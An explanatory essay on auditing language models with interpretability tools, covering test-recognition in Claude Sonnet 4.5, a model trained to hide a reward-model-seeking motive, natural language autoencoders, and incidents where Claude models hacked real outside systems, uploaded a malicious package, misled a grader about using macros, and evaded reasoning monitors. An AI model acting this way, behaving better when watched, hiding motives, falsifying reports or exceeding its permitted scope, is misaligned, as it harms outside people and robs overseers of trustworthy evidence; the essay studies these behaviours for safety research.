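A company about to release a model needs to know whether the good behaviour it measured in tests will continue in real use and, if something has already gone wrong, why. It seldom needs a full account of the model's traits. Investigators use whatever evidence they can get, including test scores and the model's written reasoning, activations and training data.

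### Scores that looked too good

The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved far less than earlier models in the company's alignment tests. The scores alone could not show whether training had made the model much safer or whether it behaved better because it recognised the tests, as the researchers suspected. They found internal representations of being tested, and when they suppressed these by steering and measured again, some of the misbehaviour returned.

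The conclusions researchers can draw from such a result depend on the controls. In an invented example, an older model misbehaves in 20% of tests and a newer one in 1%. When researchers suppress the newer model's representations of being tested, it misbehaves in 8%. When they instead subtract random vectors of the same size, it misbehaves in 3%. Steering in general therefore adds 2 points, and suppressing the test representations adds another 5. Of the 19-point improvement, about 5 points would depend on the model recognising tests, and the other 14 would remain without it.

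Even with good controls, a vector that correlates with "this is a test" may also correlate with "something here is suspicious", and a model that stops finding things suspicious could behave worse in real use too. The audit still gave people a reason to distrust the scores that more tests of the same kind could not have given. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said this work influenced how the team there now approaches interpretability.

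### A model with a planted motive

Researchers had no known answer against which to check whether Sonnet 4.5 took a given scenario for a test. To find out whether a method of investigation works, they need a model whose hidden trait they already know, usually because they introduced it themselves.

Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 used such a model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that seeks high scores from its reward model. A reward model is a separate network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The first used synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and others were harmful, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the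 model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why.

An investigator who gets an omelette recipe with chocolate in it has found an odd habit, but the recipe contains no clue about reward models. To win the game, the investigator has to find the common cause of such habits. Three of the four human teams in the original game succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but only one team lacked that access, and the training data may account for some or all of the difference.

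Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to automated agents. An agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but it failed with one trained on a corpus that left out the documents about the Oxford study. So the autoencoder may have worked largely as an indirect way of searching for incriminating documents. Such a search would be much less useful if nobody had written the problem down, or if the model had inferred it from scattered facts.

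### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoders of May 2026 were an attempt to get around this limit by replacing a sparse autoencoder's labelled units with sentences. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't grade the sentences directly. Anthropic instead counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

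1. The researchers take an activation vector h from one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this possible.

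They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared distance is 10 between the activations and their mean, and 3 between the activations and their reconstructions, then FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions from text missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

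This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also build in Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models think.

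The researchers tested for a private code by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. But these comparisons cover statements about the text, which a reader can check. It is an assumption that the same rules of thumb hold for statements about what the model is thinking.

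### The auditing game with new tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the chocolate-loving model to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied the agent's tools. The agent had no information about the original game. They trained their autoencoders on general text with no documents about the Oxford study.

Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder and talk to the model could find the hidden motive without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, read the autoencoder's descriptions along the reply, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits.

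Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did well without looking inside the model, and the new tool gave them no further benefit. They searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. They did better than agents that could also search the data from later training, because those agents assumed that the later data had caused the fault and spent their time there. The descriptions also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. Agents could find the habits through conversation, and the internal evidence was useful for connecting them to a cause.

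Some of the researchers' choices favoured the new method. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network produced text that mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. That change seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with older ones.

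### Checking a reading by other means

Since any single description may be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use them to form hypotheses and then test the hypotheses in other ways.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt supported this. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data.

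In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. From its outputs alone, the model could have been deliberately deceptive or have failed to read the tool's result. The descriptions indicated that the model had already worked out 491 itself, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph also showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 before the tool ran, and this feature outweighed the one for the tool's answer. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore supported the same account, although the graph is better evidence of how the model got its answer than of whether it meant to deceive.

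The researchers also edited descriptions and used the edits for steering. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations:

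steering vector ∝ ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

The model gave odd numbers more often with the edit than with a random vector. The edit contained no reference to odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, they tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", and succeeded about half the time.

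A newer method, described in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026), trains a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check an example by running it through the original model and measuring whether its activations point in that direction. In Qwen3.6-27B, these examples matched held-out activations better than a natural language autoencoder did, and they activated 89% of a set of sparse autoencoder features that Feng had kept out of training. The check confirms that the text activates the direction, but a person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and can get this wrong in the same way as when labelling a feature.

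### Suspicion that stays unwritten

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, partly to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. In the blackmail test, one reply never mentioned that the scenario might be artificial, but an autoencoder's description of the model's activations called it a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model.

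To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply, read a description at each one, and counted the reply as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested.

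The 4% baseline is rough because it comes from only two cases in 50. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation isn't clearly different from ordinary use. The rates also don't measure the model's degree of belief, since taking 100 tokens from each reply instead of 50 would raise them.

The researchers then changed the conditions to see whether the measure moved as it should. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it, and steering away lowered it. This is weak evidence, because they built the steering vector from the statement that the model is undergoing testing, which a tool for reading activations should detect. A better test was to make the prompts more realistic, which lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several of the differences were within the noise. But a rewritten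 chemistry question also loses its lettered options, so the result could partly reflect format, as it did with many of the probes for open models.

On the blackmail test, written remarks about testing were more common than internal signs of it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to a written remark often didn't mention tests. The absence of an internal signal is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested, and an auditor should read the reply too.

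### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In a September alignment assessment of the incidents, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

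In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The table shows what each kind of evidence added.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning during the incident | Clearly treated the results of 1% of actions as signs of the real internet |
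| Separate copies of the model reading the same results one at a time | Judged 79% to come from real systems |
| Reruns with added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45% |
| Natural language autoencoder | Indicated "real" at 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning said "simulated" |
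| Template lens, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Words of doubt at 11.6% of positions where the reasoning said "simulated", against 8.2% in matched text |

The first two rows show that the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so in context. The third matters most for explaining the attack, because if the model had acted as it did out of a sincere belief in the simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the harmful actions, and it didn't. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route to upload the package. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

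Another set of reruns points to momentum. When the researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The internal readings fit the suspicion that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but they add little evidence for it. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for a model in an environment that really is simulated, since a description may use "real" loosely when a web page loads. In 4% of the answers where Mythos 5 denied doing harm, descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalising. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so "building a justification" may only describe that text.

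An internal research model from a separate incident offers a slightly better comparison. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said no and then carried on anyway, and 10 of these (about 5%) showed a stable sign of rationalising. None of the answers in which it chose to stop showed such a sign, but there were only about 15 of them for this question. Even if the rate were also 5% among those answers, a group that small would contain no signs about half the time.

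Behavioural evidence was enough to explain much of the third incident without examining activations. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and it wrote openly that the company's website was real. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a business registered years earlier left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. Adding a notice that access was forbidden lowered it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. The attack therefore depended on whether the model thought it had permission.

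Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That is a reasonable policy for a new set of tools, but written reasoning also produced the mistaken explanation in July. The correction came mostly from the reruns, which don't depend on the model's honesty. A month later, the company published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about another test of Mythos 5, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

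### Written reasoning as a source of evidence

A model's written reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records, those that checked the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them, too, to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Reasoning may also be missing from the text. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. Its output didn't explain why. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader.

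Such gaps seem to be growing. In its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute said that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also said other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

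Internal evidence becomes more valuable when a model writes less, but it also becomes harder to validate. Investigators currently gain confidence in a reading of the model's internals partly by comparing it with what the model writes. With less text to compare, they will have to rely more on planted traits, reruns and steering to find out whether their tools work.

The computation required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every position in a 10,000-token record takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and the Mythos 5 incident involved 1,881 actions. Probes need little enough computation to run all the time, but they detect only what they were trained to detect. One sensible approach would be to use probes to select passages for the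 autoencoder to describe.

### How much of a model researchers need to understand

These investigations used partial internal evidence, and none needed a complete circuit. Researchers disagree about whether the field should still aim for complete explanations.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims to work out a network's whole mechanism, to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now starts from problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress with test tasks on current models. On this view, a direction in a model's activations that helps an auditor is worth using even if no one can say which components compute it.

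Anthropic's team has moved the same way, largely because of recent events. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons it gives are that written reasoning is becoming less useful, that incidents like those of the summer need explaining, and that researchers need to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, since alignment training often generalises poorly.

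The team also studies models at higher levels of abstraction. In July 2026, for example, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models have a privileged set of representations that they are ready to put into words and can use flexibly in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. The idea comes from theories of conscious access in people, though Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. If they are right, investigators who want to know what a model was considering when it acted could start with this set, without examining most of the network's computation.

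Reverse-engineering is worth continuing partly because, as Cammarata argues, researchers gave up on it for a bad reason. InceptionV1, an early image model, made networks look too tangled to understand, because almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are. If language models are as readable as Goodfire's work on neurons suggests, AI agents could run the very large number of experiments needed, and a full account might take less work than it seemed to in 2025.

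A natural language autoencoder can describe what an activation encodes at one position, but not how the model computed it or which algorithm the model is running. It may also miss whatever the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger, which mechanistic methods can sometimes detect even when the model can't report it. An auditor who relied only on the autoencoder's descriptions could therefore approve a model with a hidden trigger.

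The pragmatists have the stronger argument on present evidence, because their methods have already changed what people believe about particular models. But their approach depends heavily on good test tasks. A tool that finds planted motives may do worse with motives that arise on their own, and a probe can score well on evaluation awareness just by detecting lettered answer options. Researchers need some knowledge of mechanism to notice when this has happened.

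The two programmes can also share a test. Shone and Dunlap used ordinary neurons, the units that Cammarata favours, to study "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge inside the network instead of removing it, even though a model scores lower on questions about cyberattacks after unlearning. The neurons helped to show how the methods hid it.
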